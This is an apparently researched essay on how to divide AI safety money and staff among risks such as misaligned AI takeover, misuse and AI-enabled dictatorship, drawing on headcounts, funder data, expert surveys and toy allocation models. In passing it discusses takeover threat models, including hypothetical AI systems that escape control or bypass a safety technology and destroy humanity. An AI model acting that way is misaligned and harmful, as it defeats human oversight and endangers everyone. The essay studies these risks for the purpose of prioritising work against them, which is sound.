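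The figures for AI companies are particularly uncertain. McAleese's technical list has 90 people at four companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which could mean several hundred people.

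The analysis has no separate total for work on misuse. When a reader asked whether it covered only misalignment, McAleese replied that much of the technical work, such as research on "jailbreaks" that get around a model's safeguards, bears on both misalignment and misuse. The category closest to misuse, AI security, has 21 people at five organisations. The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models can attack computer networks, but its 50 technical staff are listed under evaluations. The list includes no biosecurity organisations. The only technical category that seems related to the risk of a permanent dictatorship is "lock-in risk research", which has one organisation with two people.

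### Money

Funding for AI safety has grown greatly since 2017. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million from effective altruist funders alone for 2019. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was on track in September to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year.

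Two funders' figures allow a comparison with biosecurity. The figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, come from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorted 89 organisations by the work described on their websites.

| Funder and year | AI | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
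| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $29 million | $2.6 million | 8% |

Coefficient's biosecurity share hardly changed while both budgets doubled. By September 2026 it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity that year, so its biosecurity work was still growing quickly.

The last column does not show the share of money spent on preventing misuse, because biosecurity grants can also protect people from natural pandemics and from plagues that terrorists make without AI, and defences against AI-assisted hacking may be counted under AI. Coefficient says its AI total covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", such as training new researchers. The description does not mention policy, so the total may leave out some governance grants.

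Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists 13 funders. Its estimates of their giving total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but count some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The bulletin estimates Coefficient's 2025 AI grants at $409 million, which is $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure. The bulletin's figure is higher because it combines two public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly.

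Several of these funders support misuse work without saying how much they spend on it. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million this year, has a programme that covers resistance to biological and cyber attacks, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of those grants by November. If half of that $250 million went to biological and cyber defence, it would be close to Coefficient's biosecurity spending up to September. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million, includes preventing misuse among its priorities, along with AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems.

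Only *A genealogy of AI safety* breaks funding down into technical and governance work, using its own database of events and grants from 2005 to mid-2026. Grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. By these figures, governance received 43% of the combined total in 2023, close to its 45% share of McAleese's headcount. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the database omits a great deal of money. It has only about $1 million of grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. That is too little to employ the 122 people McAleese lists at organisations in that category, including all 40 at Anthropic. Companies and investors pay for most of that work.

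The same database attributes about $340 million to government bodies, led by the UK AI Security Institute with $159 million and another British agency, ARIA, with $74 million. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union supply smaller amounts. The database's conclusion that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023 looks wrong, because the database records $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, yet Coefficient alone committed $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025. The database also classes the British institute's founding money as "field-building", although the institute tests models and funds alignment research. Reclassifying that one large grant would considerably change the split between categories.

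A better breakdown may come from Trace, a database that Manifund released in 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, it tracks $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants since 2003. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels and may have mislabeled some grants, and that some totals are guesses because the funders publish nothing. Trace also covers only grants, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

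### What the Summit's guests wanted

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed guests before its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

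That 25% isn't strictly a figure for AI, because the question didn't name a cause. One guest was thinking mainly of events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Guests also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still greatly influenced it.

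Respondents then said whether the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various causes "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the strongest support, averaging +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the future go well rather than just avoid catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Work on misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

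With 59 people, an average of −0.14 means the scores sum to about −8. The average would have been positive if nine guests had each answered one step higher on the scale. Support for work on human takeover is far more secure, since the scores for it sum to about +46.

The average of −0.14 also combines opposing views. The survey asked guests when there would be an even chance of artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Guests who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more resources into addressing misaligned AI takeover, and those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards fewer. A funder would therefore do better to consider which dates are more credible than to treat the average as a mild preference for fewer resources.

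The survey doesn't explain why dates mattered so much. Guests who expected AI sooner tended to see more existential risk, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25. They may also have thought alignment researchers had too little time at the present rate of work, while guests with later dates may have expected the field to grow enough without extra help.

In another question, 58 guests chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the US were chosen most often. Only 15%, about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14.

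### Wanting less for the largest risk

This doesn't show that the guests thought misaligned AI was a small danger. They never divided their 25% among causes. The question was about the next dollar or researcher, whose value depends on both the size of the risk and how much good work others are already doing. Someone could attribute half of all existential risk to misaligned AI and still want the next ten recruits to study permanent dictatorship, because hundreds of people already do technical research and only a handful study dictatorship.

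Some guests explained their answers. One thought that all the causes deserved much more support, and so answered according to which seemed most neglected. Another wanted less of the community's effort to go to AI-assisted bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more to authoritarian states because those same agencies were a likely source of the danger. A third gave human takeover a high rating partly because politicians and the public might understand it more easily, a reason that concerns how easy the work would be rather than how likely a takeover is.

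A low score for a cause also doesn't imply a low score for any particular kind of work. Treaties and company rules can reduce the risk of a misaligned takeover, and one guest thought that information security, biosecurity and nuclear security were the way to avoid one. Another wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI and would have rated it "much more". A guest with that view might give misaligned takeover a high score and still leave technical research out of their three sub-fields.

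Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has since put a lot of money into the work that guests ranked tenth. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Coefficient's head of AI safety grants expects transformative AI sooner than before, and the Summit guests who expected it early were the ones who wanted more effort to go to misaligned AI. Technical research can also use large sums that advocacy may not be able to, because it needs computing power and has to compete with AI companies for staff. These grants make the "current margin" of February out of date, and a guest who thought technical research was well supplied then would have more reason to think so now.

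### Objections to the Summit survey

A critic who commented on the published results thought the organisers had created an echo chamber by inviting people partly because they shared an outlook, giving them essays by prominent members of the same circle, polling them, and presenting the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

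The organiser who replied accepted that the guests shared an outlook, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. Another reader thought this missed the point, because several groups care about existential risk but disagree about what to do. The reader named the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people around Anthropic. A guest estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented. The reader cared more about whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each group, and guessed they had done neither very well nor very badly.

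This objection is serious for any claim about the whole field. Campaigners for a pause would probably have rated some options very differently, and if more of them had been among the respondents, the −0.14 could easily have been positive. The objection matters less to a funder who wants to know what this group thinks, since its members run many of the organisations that would spend the money.

The critic's second complaint was that widely read essays by high-status people had promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority, and that the organisers had put these essays on the reading list. The organiser confirmed that some talks and popular essays emphasised this risk and that some guests had seen them before answering. But the organisers had soon switched from ranking essays by their own preferences to ranking them by guests' votes. Essays on the dangers of AI that obeys the wrong people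 received many votes, while some of the organisers' early choices received few. The organiser did not have complete data, but also thought many guests had probably answered before reading the essays or seeing the full agenda.

The votes don't show whether the essays influenced the guests' answers, because guests may have voted for essays they already agreed with or for essays that had just persuaded them. The time of each reply would be better evidence. If guests who answered before the reading list appeared gave just as much priority to the risk of human takeover, the essays cannot explain the result.

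The third objection was that guests may have understood the word "margin" differently. Some may have assumed that the total budget was growing and considered where the new money should go. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one cause meant less for another. For example, two guests might both want to raise spending on misaligned AI from $50 million to $60 million, and on human takeover from $5 million to $40 million. The first answers "more" to both. The second answers "less" for misaligned AI because its share of the two would fall from 91% to 60%, so the same plan produces scores with opposite signs.

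The organiser's reply did not address this point. Nobody knows how many guests used each interpretation, so the minus sign in −0.14 is nearly meaningless. The order of the causes is more reliable. In the example, both guests want spending on human takeover to grow faster, and neither interpretation would put misaligned AI ahead.

### Polls of researchers and security specialists

Other polls about priorities have mostly compared projects within one kind of work. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do. Next came practical methods for training existing kinds of AI to behave well, then plans to have AI solve the alignment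 problem, and finally theoretical work.

The same researchers generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed and that current projects left many plausible approaches unexplored. Berg and colleagues conclude that people should pursue neglected approaches, as their own company, AE Studio, does. But roughly two thirds of the researchers also supported pausing or slowing AI development, and someone who doubts that research will succeed in time could just as reasonably fund a campaign for a pause. In the poll, the researchers were not asked to choose between the two.

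O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to asking where effort would help. The eight-person team, which included three people from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had 53 specialists rate 105 areas of technical research on importance and tractability (how readily more work would produce progress). *Expert Survey* reports that the most promising areas centred on early warning and monitoring. They included tests of whether AI systems can deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as better oversight of AI agents.

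A budget is hard to divide neatly between alignment and misuse, because the same team could run a test for deception, which is mainly about misaligned AI, and a test for weapons skills, which is mainly about misuse. All 105 areas rated were technical, so the ratings can't show whether the specialists would have preferred a treaty or a new law to any of these areas.

*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, ranks areas of work separately by importance and cost-effectiveness. The ten most important areas tend to need large institutions, government action or deep technical research. These include partnerships between AI companies and governments, and methods that would allow wide use of computer chips that keep data secret even while processing it. The most cost-effective areas are more basic, such as shared resources, procedures for assessing security and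 incident response plans. Many of the most important projects are also among the hardest to carry out. The Summit survey did not separate importance from cost-effectiveness, so its guests could give a cause a low score because it seemed unimportant or because more money seemed unlikely to help.

### The missing pair of questions

No published survey seems to have asked the same people to divide both the risk and the effort among the causes of an AI catastrophe. The safety researchers surveyed in 2020 divided only the risk, and the Delphi panel did not divide a budget among countermeasures. The Summit's guests estimated one total probability, then rated the causes without estimating a probability for each.

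The 2022 forecasting tournament came closest, because its participants both estimated risks and divided resources among them. But it treated AI as a single item, so the answers show how participants would have divided money between AI and nuclear war, not between alignment research and work against dictatorship.

The Summit's organisers could fill most of this gap by also asking each guest what share of the risk belongs to each cause and how they would divide an extra $10 million among the causes if all other spending stayed the same. The fixed sum would also remove the confusion over "margin". If the 43 guests who wanted more resources for work on human takeover gave it only a tenth of the risk, they would be favouring it because it is neglected or because of how much the money could achieve there, and a funder could check both reasons against the lists of staff and grants.

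## From shares of risk to shares of effort

How a funder should divide effort depends on more than how experts divide the risk. If half of the risk comes from misaligned AI, giving half of the money to alignment research is exactly right under some assumptions, but under others that are also defensible, the right share could be a tenth or three quarters.

### When half the risk deserves half the effort

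Suppose that each cause of catastrophe has its own kind of work, and that each doubling of the effort on a cause removes the same amount of risk. That amount is proportional to r × a, where r is the cause's share of the risk and a is its tractability, or how readily more work reduces it. If a cause already receives x dollars, one more dollar raises its funding by a fraction 1/x, so the risk that dollar removes is proportional to r × a / x. As long as this figure is higher for one cause than for another, the funder can do better by moving a dollar to the cause with the higher figure. There is nothing left to gain when the figure is the same for every cause, which happens when x is proportional to r × a:

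Best share of effort for a cause = (r × a) / (sum of r × a over all causes)

Here is an invented example:

| Cause | Share of risk | Tractability | r × a | Best share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 50% | 1 | 50 | 40% |
| Misuse | 25% | 2 | 50 | 40% |
| Gradual loss of control | 25% | 1 | 25 | 20% |

Misuse accounts for half as much risk as takeover but is twice as tractable, so it deserves as much effort. If all three causes were equally tractable, effort would be divided in proportion to risk, and takeover would get exactly half.

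Tractabilities may differ by much more than a factor of two. The forum reference entry *Tractability* lists a 2022 essay in which Thomas Kwa argues that, under certain assumptions, the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range. Kwa's point was that problems don't differ dramatically in tractability, and a hundredfold range is small compared with the difference in scale between, say, a rare disease and human extinction. But even much smaller differences in tractability greatly affect how to divide a budget. If two causes carry equal risk and one is three times as tractable as the other, it should get 75% of the money.

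*Areas of Endeavour*, an essay by Cotton-Barratt for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a defence of the rule about doublings. It models a research field as many separate problems of very different difficulty, with about as many that take 1 to 10 units of work as take 10 to 100. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, and harder ones are no more valuable on average, each tenfold increase in total effort solves about as many new problems as the last and does about as much good. The same is roughly true of each doubling. The pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. Alignment could depend on one such discovery, but Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a single problem is, the expected benefit of working on it also grows by roughly the same amount with each doubling of effort.

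According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) assumes the doubling rule for its grants by default. But in 2021 it modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell's returns with a curve on which the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to spending to the power 0.375 rather than to spending itself. On that curve, a cause with twice the risk of another and the same tractability should get 6.3 times as much money. If three equally tractable causes had risk shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, the largest would get 76% of the money. A funder who divided money in proportion to risk would therefore spread it too evenly.

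### One kind of work, several causes

One kind of safety work can reduce the risk from several causes. Maria, the invented researcher, thought that governance would reduce the risk in all five of her stories. To allow for this, we can replace each cause's single tractability with a row of effects, one for each kind of work. Each effect is the percentage of that cause's risk that one doubling of the work would remove. The numbers below are also invented.

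| Cause | Share of risk | Technical alignment work | Governance work | Misuse work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 35% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Gradual loss of control | 15% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Misuse and war | 25% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Other | 25% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Total risk removed | | 11% | 10% | 5% |

Each total in the bottom row is the sum of the effects in its column, each multiplied by the cause's share of the risk. For technical work this is (0.35 × 0.20) + (0.15 × 0.10) + (0.25 × 0.05) + (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.11. The earlier argument about moving dollars still applies, so the best share for each kind of work is its total divided by the sum of the three totals, which is 0.26. Technical work should get about 42% of the effort, governance 38% and misuse work 19%.

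Now change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Technical | Governance | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Takeover has 50% of the risk, and each other cause has 5 points less | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Governance is twice as effective | 31% | 56% | 14% |

Raising takeover's share of the risk by 15 points, which would be a big difference between two surveys, changes technical work's share of effort by 6 points. Doubling the estimated effect of governance changes technical work's share by 12 points and governance's own share by 17, and nobody knows that effect to within a factor of two. A funder would probably learn more by asking what a new law would change than by refining the estimate of how likely a takeover is.

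The split matters less here because each kind of work affects several causes. Governance reduces the risk from every cause by 10%, so it reduces the total risk by 10% however that risk is divided. If each kind of work affected only one cause, doubling a cause's share of the risk would change r × a as much as doubling the effectiveness of work on it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, would object to putting one number in each cell. They describe each route to catastrophe as a chain: something goes wrong, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and civilisation fails to recover. Different safeguards break different links, and blocking one route can leave others open. This is a fair criticism of the table, whose "takeover" row combines many such chains. But a funder still has to decide, and any decision assumes some effects, even if nobody writes them down.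 Their framework also suggests adding a column for work that helps survivors rebuild. Such work could reduce the risk from many kinds of disaster, though it would do little if humanity had slowly handed over control and had nothing to rebuild.

### What the surveys can supply

The conditional splits from 2020 can supply the risk shares, but estimates of how far work would reduce each risk are harder to find. Bensinger's two-question survey asked what two million researcher-years of technical work would achieve, so its answers give an upper limit on the effect of technical work. One respondent's answers implied that this effort could remove at most 22% of the risk from misaligned AI, and another's implied at most 83%.

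These ceilings imply rough effects per doubling. McAleese counted about 600 people in technical safety work in 2025, who would put in 12,000 researcher-years if they all worked for 20 years. Two million researcher-years is about 167 times as many, or 7.4 doublings. The more hopeful respondent's ceiling therefore averages 11% of the original risk per doubling, and the less hopeful one's 3%. Both are well below the invented 20% for takeover, which was too high to hold for long because five such doublings would remove all the risk. If the whole technical column shrinks in proportion and the other columns stay the same, technical work's best share falls from 42% to 29% with the more hopeful respondent's ceiling, and to 10% with the other's.

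Alignment research may deserve more than 10%. The figures in the governance and misuse columns are still invented, and equally careful ceilings might shrink them as much. The early doublings of research may also achieve more than the late ones. But the two respondents' estimates of what research can do differed by a factor of almost four, and a disagreement of that size changes the budget more than most disagreements about the causes would.

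The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives some indication of tractability. Its experts thought feasible countermeasures would reduce the probability of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals by 47%, from weapons and cyberattacks by 43%, and from power centralisation by 39%. If a funder used these figures as tractabilities for causes with 50%, 25% and 25% of the risk, the best shares of effort would be 53%, 24% and 22%. These are close to the shares of risk, which is the best support in the surveys for the simple inference from shares of risk to shares of effort.

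The support is weak because the experts never said what the countermeasures would cost. If it takes ten times as much money to cut misalignment by 47% as to cut cyberattacks by 43%, misalignment is far less tractable. The scenario without countermeasures also assumes that organisations add no safeguards specific to AI, so the falls describe the first serious efforts, which may be much cheaper than later ones. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found a lack of acknowledgement of those risks, which is consistent with the assumption of no added safeguards.

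### Neglected causes

The formula gives the best division of the whole field's effort, but the best use of a single funder's next dollar depends on what others have already spent. Suppose the field spends $80 million on takeover, $10 million on misuse and $10 million on gradual loss of control, while the best shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, as in the first example. The value of the next dollar is proportional to r × a / x, which is 50/80 for takeover and 50/10 for misuse. A dollar for misuse therefore removes eight times as much risk as a dollar for takeover, although takeover is the larger danger. A new funder with $20 million would remove the most risk by giving about $17 million to misuse, $3 million to gradual loss of control and nothing to takeover.

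The forum essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* warns against relying on this argument. If all other donors shared your values and knowledge and wanted their money to do as much good as possible, they would already have moved it out of crowded causes until an extra dollar did equal good in every funded cause. Causes would go unfunded only because money did less good there. Real donors are less rational, but if they know something you don't, a lack of funding is still some evidence that a cause is less important or less tractable than it looks.

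The essay's remedy is to look for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their impact, such as a difference in values. Some work on AI risk is neglected for such reasons. A government has more reason to pay for defence against foreign hackers than for limits on its own power. AI companies gain from research that makes their products more reliable, but lose customers or time if someone persuades a legislature to slow them down. So a funder has more reason to treat neglect as a sign that funding would be useful for work on preventing dictatorship than for, say, an obscure theory of alignment that many informed researchers have considered and chosen not to pursue.

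Neglected causes may also be too small for an extra dollar to achieve anything. According to the essay, competition pushes firms to expand until their returns diminish, and the same may happen to some charities with strategic donors, but this is less likely where donors pay little attention to cost-effectiveness. Politics has thresholds, since a bill with 40% of the votes fails just like a bill with 10%. *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) studies how to allocate a budget in such cases. In one of its examples, a country with widespread HIV has a very limited supply of a drug, and giving every region an equal amount might hardly slow new infections. Similarly, a funder who gives ten small campaigns a tenth of what each needs could achieve nothing. But if nobody knows where the threshold is, each extra dollar has some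 chance of crossing it, so the expected returns are smoother than the actual ones.

### Work that needs other work

The good that one kind of work does often depends on what else is happening, so effects can't always be added up. Suppose that a takeover is averted only if researchers find a way to align powerful systems and developers use it. With a 50% chance of finding one and a 40% chance that developers use it, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If research raises the first chance to 70%, the chance of success rises to 28%. If regulation instead raises the second to 60%, it rises to 30%. Doing both raises it to 42%, a gain of 22 points, compared with 18 for the two separate gains added together. A funder who evaluated research and regulation one at a time would therefore undervalue them.

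Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe the opposite arrangement, in which any one success is enough. Humanity survives if the science proves too hard, if people ban dangerous research, if powerful systems turn out to have no goal that leads them to destroy us, or if people can detect and disable those that do. The catastrophe needs all four layers to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure. They imagine an "alignment fan" who gives the layers chances of success of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then:

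0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

Raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 60% would lower the probability of catastrophe to 17.3%, while raising the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% would lower it only to 18.9%. Ten more points reduce the risk more on a strong layer than on a weak one because they remove a larger fraction of its remaining failures, but they may also be harder to gain there. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the best strategy depends both on which survival stories are likely and on how far people can change their likelihood. This is the same reasoning as r × a, applied to survival. But their model doesn't divide the risk by cause, because every catastrophe in it requires governance, alignment and oversight all to fail.

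Advocates of governance also argue that it can help technical work by slowing AI development, which would give researchers longer to solve the technical problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models one laboratory as it goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of the laboratory's computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Computing power for more safety research can come from either capability research or customers. Taking it from capability research slows progress, so safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each new level of capability. But slower progress also means more months with dangerous systems in use, so delay has a downside even for someone who cares only about risk.

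In the model's main scenario, safety research can get extra computing power from the share that serves customers, without slowing AI progress. This shift lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. The best plan puts relatively more effort into safety early, because knowledge gained early protects at every later stage. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts, but they give good reason to think that research can help even if governance doesn't stop AI progress first.

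The result in this example still depends heavily on governance, because a regulator chooses how the laboratory divides its computing power. Without the regulator, the extra safety research might not happen. The regulator, in turn, would have no use for the customers' computing power if there were no research to run on it. There is therefore no correct way to divide the 24 points between governance and research.

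Gan models only misaligned AI, so the results can't show how to divide money between misalignment and misuse. Growiec and Prettner (2026) can't show this either. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they calculate what a benevolent planner would pay to avoid an AI takeover, and find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in safety and alignment research. They add that their conclusion could be stronger, since they left out accidents and misuse. That follows for safety spending in general, but for alignment research only if such research doesn't make misuse worse.

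### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that alignment research might make misuse more likely. Someone who wants to set up a dictatorship with AI needs systems that reliably carry out long plans, and a system with its own goals would be unreliable. Alignment research makes systems more reliable. They examine methods that train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and methods that alter its internal activity to make it more honest or more helpful. Whoever controls the model can use the same methods to make it more deceptive or more loyal to one person. The developers of constitutional AI, which replaces most human ratings with a model's own, admitted that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

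An aligned system might instead refuse to help. If it had the goal of resisting misuse and were more capable than any human, it should usually succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this but doubt that developers will build such a system. Customers want assistants that do as they are told, and some safety researchers want systems that humans can always correct, which a usurper could also redirect. The two authors think that robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, could lead to catastrophic misuse in fewer direct ways.

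*Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, but it opposes halting alignment research. Without safeguards, criminals and terrorists could use AI models much more easily, and misaligned systems would become more dangerous as they acted with less supervision. Alignment research therefore both raises and lowers the risk of misuse, and its net effect on that risk is uncertain.

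The second worked example assumed that each doubling of technical work reduces the risk from misuse and war by 5%. If each doubling increased that risk by 5% instead, the best share of effort for technical work would fall from 42% to 36%. If it increased the risk by 20%, as much as misuse work reduces it, the best share would be 24%. This side effect is a reason to put less effort into alignment and to choose projects carefully, but not to stop the work, even in the 20% case.

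Governance seems to have fewer side effects of this kind. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that easing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying who is liable for harm would each reduce the risk of both takeover and misuse. They consider this a good but not conclusive reason to favour such measures over narrow technical work. They add that laws can affect misuse at every stage but can do little about a sufficiently powerful system with the goal of disempowering humanity once it has escaped control. Release rules could still reduce one risk and increase another, because publishing a model's internal parameters lets more criminals misuse it, while keeping them secret concentrates power in the few companies that have them.

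### Moving people and choosing the order

A funder can quickly move money from alignment to governance, but a mathematician who studies neural networks can't become a good treaty negotiator as fast. If people are half as productive after switching, they should switch only when the new work is more than twice as valuable at the margin, and many of the differences in the worked examples are smaller than that. Computing power is easier to reallocate than people. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its own as "a single, fungible pool", although the company also warns that some infrastructure might suit new needs poorly.

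In a growing field, however, few people need to switch jobs. By McAleese's count, about 55% of safety staff do technical work, and the field grows by roughly a quarter each year. If every new recruit for one year did non-technical work, the technical share would fall to 44% without any existing staff switching. How quickly organisations can train recruits would then limit how they spend this year's budget, but it isn't a permanent objection to rebalancing.

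The order of events affects how much preventing one of them reduces the total risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that misuse destroys civilisation in the next decade and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that AI takes over later. The total risk is 10% + (90% × 20%) = 28%, and misuse accounts for 36% of it. But preventing misuse would leave the 20% risk of takeover, so the total would fall by only 8 points, or 29%. If the chance of a later takeover were 90% instead, the total would be 91%, and preventing misuse would reduce it by only 1 point. On this calculation, someone very pessimistic about takeover has little reason to work on earlier dangers. But surviving the decade would also give people ten more years to make takeover less likely, and the calculation leaves out whatever they do in that time.

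Cappelen and colleagues argue that preventing small accidents could make a ban on AI development less likely. They imagine a powerful AI system that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology hadn't stopped it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a later system that can bypass the technology destroys humanity. They suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should work on "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or near miss into political action.

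They don't conclude that anyone should allow accidents, since an accident does harm and any single one may barely change the chance of a ban. An accident could also make governments hurry to build more powerful systems for their own defence. The useful part of the argument is about near misses. A laboratory that stops an attack and publishes what happened prevents the harm and still provides much of the warning, so the two aims conflict less than the imagined case suggests.

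### Whose split to fund

A field as divided as the researchers surveyed in 2020 can allocate money according to the average of everyone's views, or let each camp allocate its own money according to its own views. Both methods can produce the same allocation. Suppose one camp attributes 90% of the risk to takeover and 10% to misuse, and another attributes 40% to takeover and 60% to misuse. Each has $50 million, and the two causes are equally tractable. If each camp divides its money in proportion to its own estimates, work on takeover gets $45 million from the first and $20 million from the second. That is 65% of the total, which is also the average of the two camps' estimates for takeover.

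The result changes when the camps react to each other. The first camp wants takeover to get $90 million of the combined $100 million, so it gives its entire $50 million to takeover. The second camp wants takeover to get only $40 million, sees that takeover already has $50 million, and gives all its own money to misuse. The money ends up evenly split, which neither camp wanted and the average view doesn't support. Each camp followed the sensible rule of funding what others neglect. They could avoid this result by agreeing on a joint budget or by promising to ignore each other's grants.

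Separate budgets also don't depend on how much risk each camp sees. If one camp sees a 40% risk of takeover and the other a 2% risk of war, each cause still gets half of the money. A funder who finds both camps equally credible and wants to reduce the risk as much as possible should instead average their probabilities and give takeover about 95% of the money. But this would give everyone who wants money a reason to report a higher risk, so fixed budgets, though cruder, are harder to game.

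In the second worked example, suppose a funder believes that governance is twice as effective as it really is and gives it 56% of the money. A correctly divided budget 6% smaller would achieve as much, so the error in effect wastes 6% of the budget. Dividing the money into equal thirds wastes about 5%, and giving technical work 90% and the other two areas 5% each wastes more than half. Small errors hardly matter because returns near the best division are almost equal, while large errors leave cheap opportunities unused.

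This is the main argument for hedging, and it applies to the field as a whole. An individual donor doesn't need a balanced portfolio if others supply the rest of it. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* similarly argues that altruists have no incentive to diversify their investments the way ordinary investors do, and should care how their risks correlate with the market's. A small donor can reasonably give everything to one neglected organisation, but Coefficient Giving, which supplies more than half the money on Manifund's list of funders, can't count on others to correct its mistakes.

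A funder could also pay for research to settle which division is best. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to support research that reduces decision-relevant uncertainty, and advises decision-makers in general to prefer investments that are valuable in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards and monitoring. In the worked example, however, the research would be worth little. A funder who thinks governance is equally likely to remove 10% or 20% of the risk per doubling can plan for 15%. Whichever figure is true, this compromise costs no more than 2% of the budget, so spending 5% to find out would not be worthwhile.

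Research is much more valuable when it is unclear whether a kind of work helps at all. If half of the governance projects a funder supports make the race between developers worse, or if a popular alignment method mainly helps would-be dictators, identifying the harmful work could save a large part of the budget. The same applies to gradual loss of control, where the first question is whether any existing kind of work reduces the risk.
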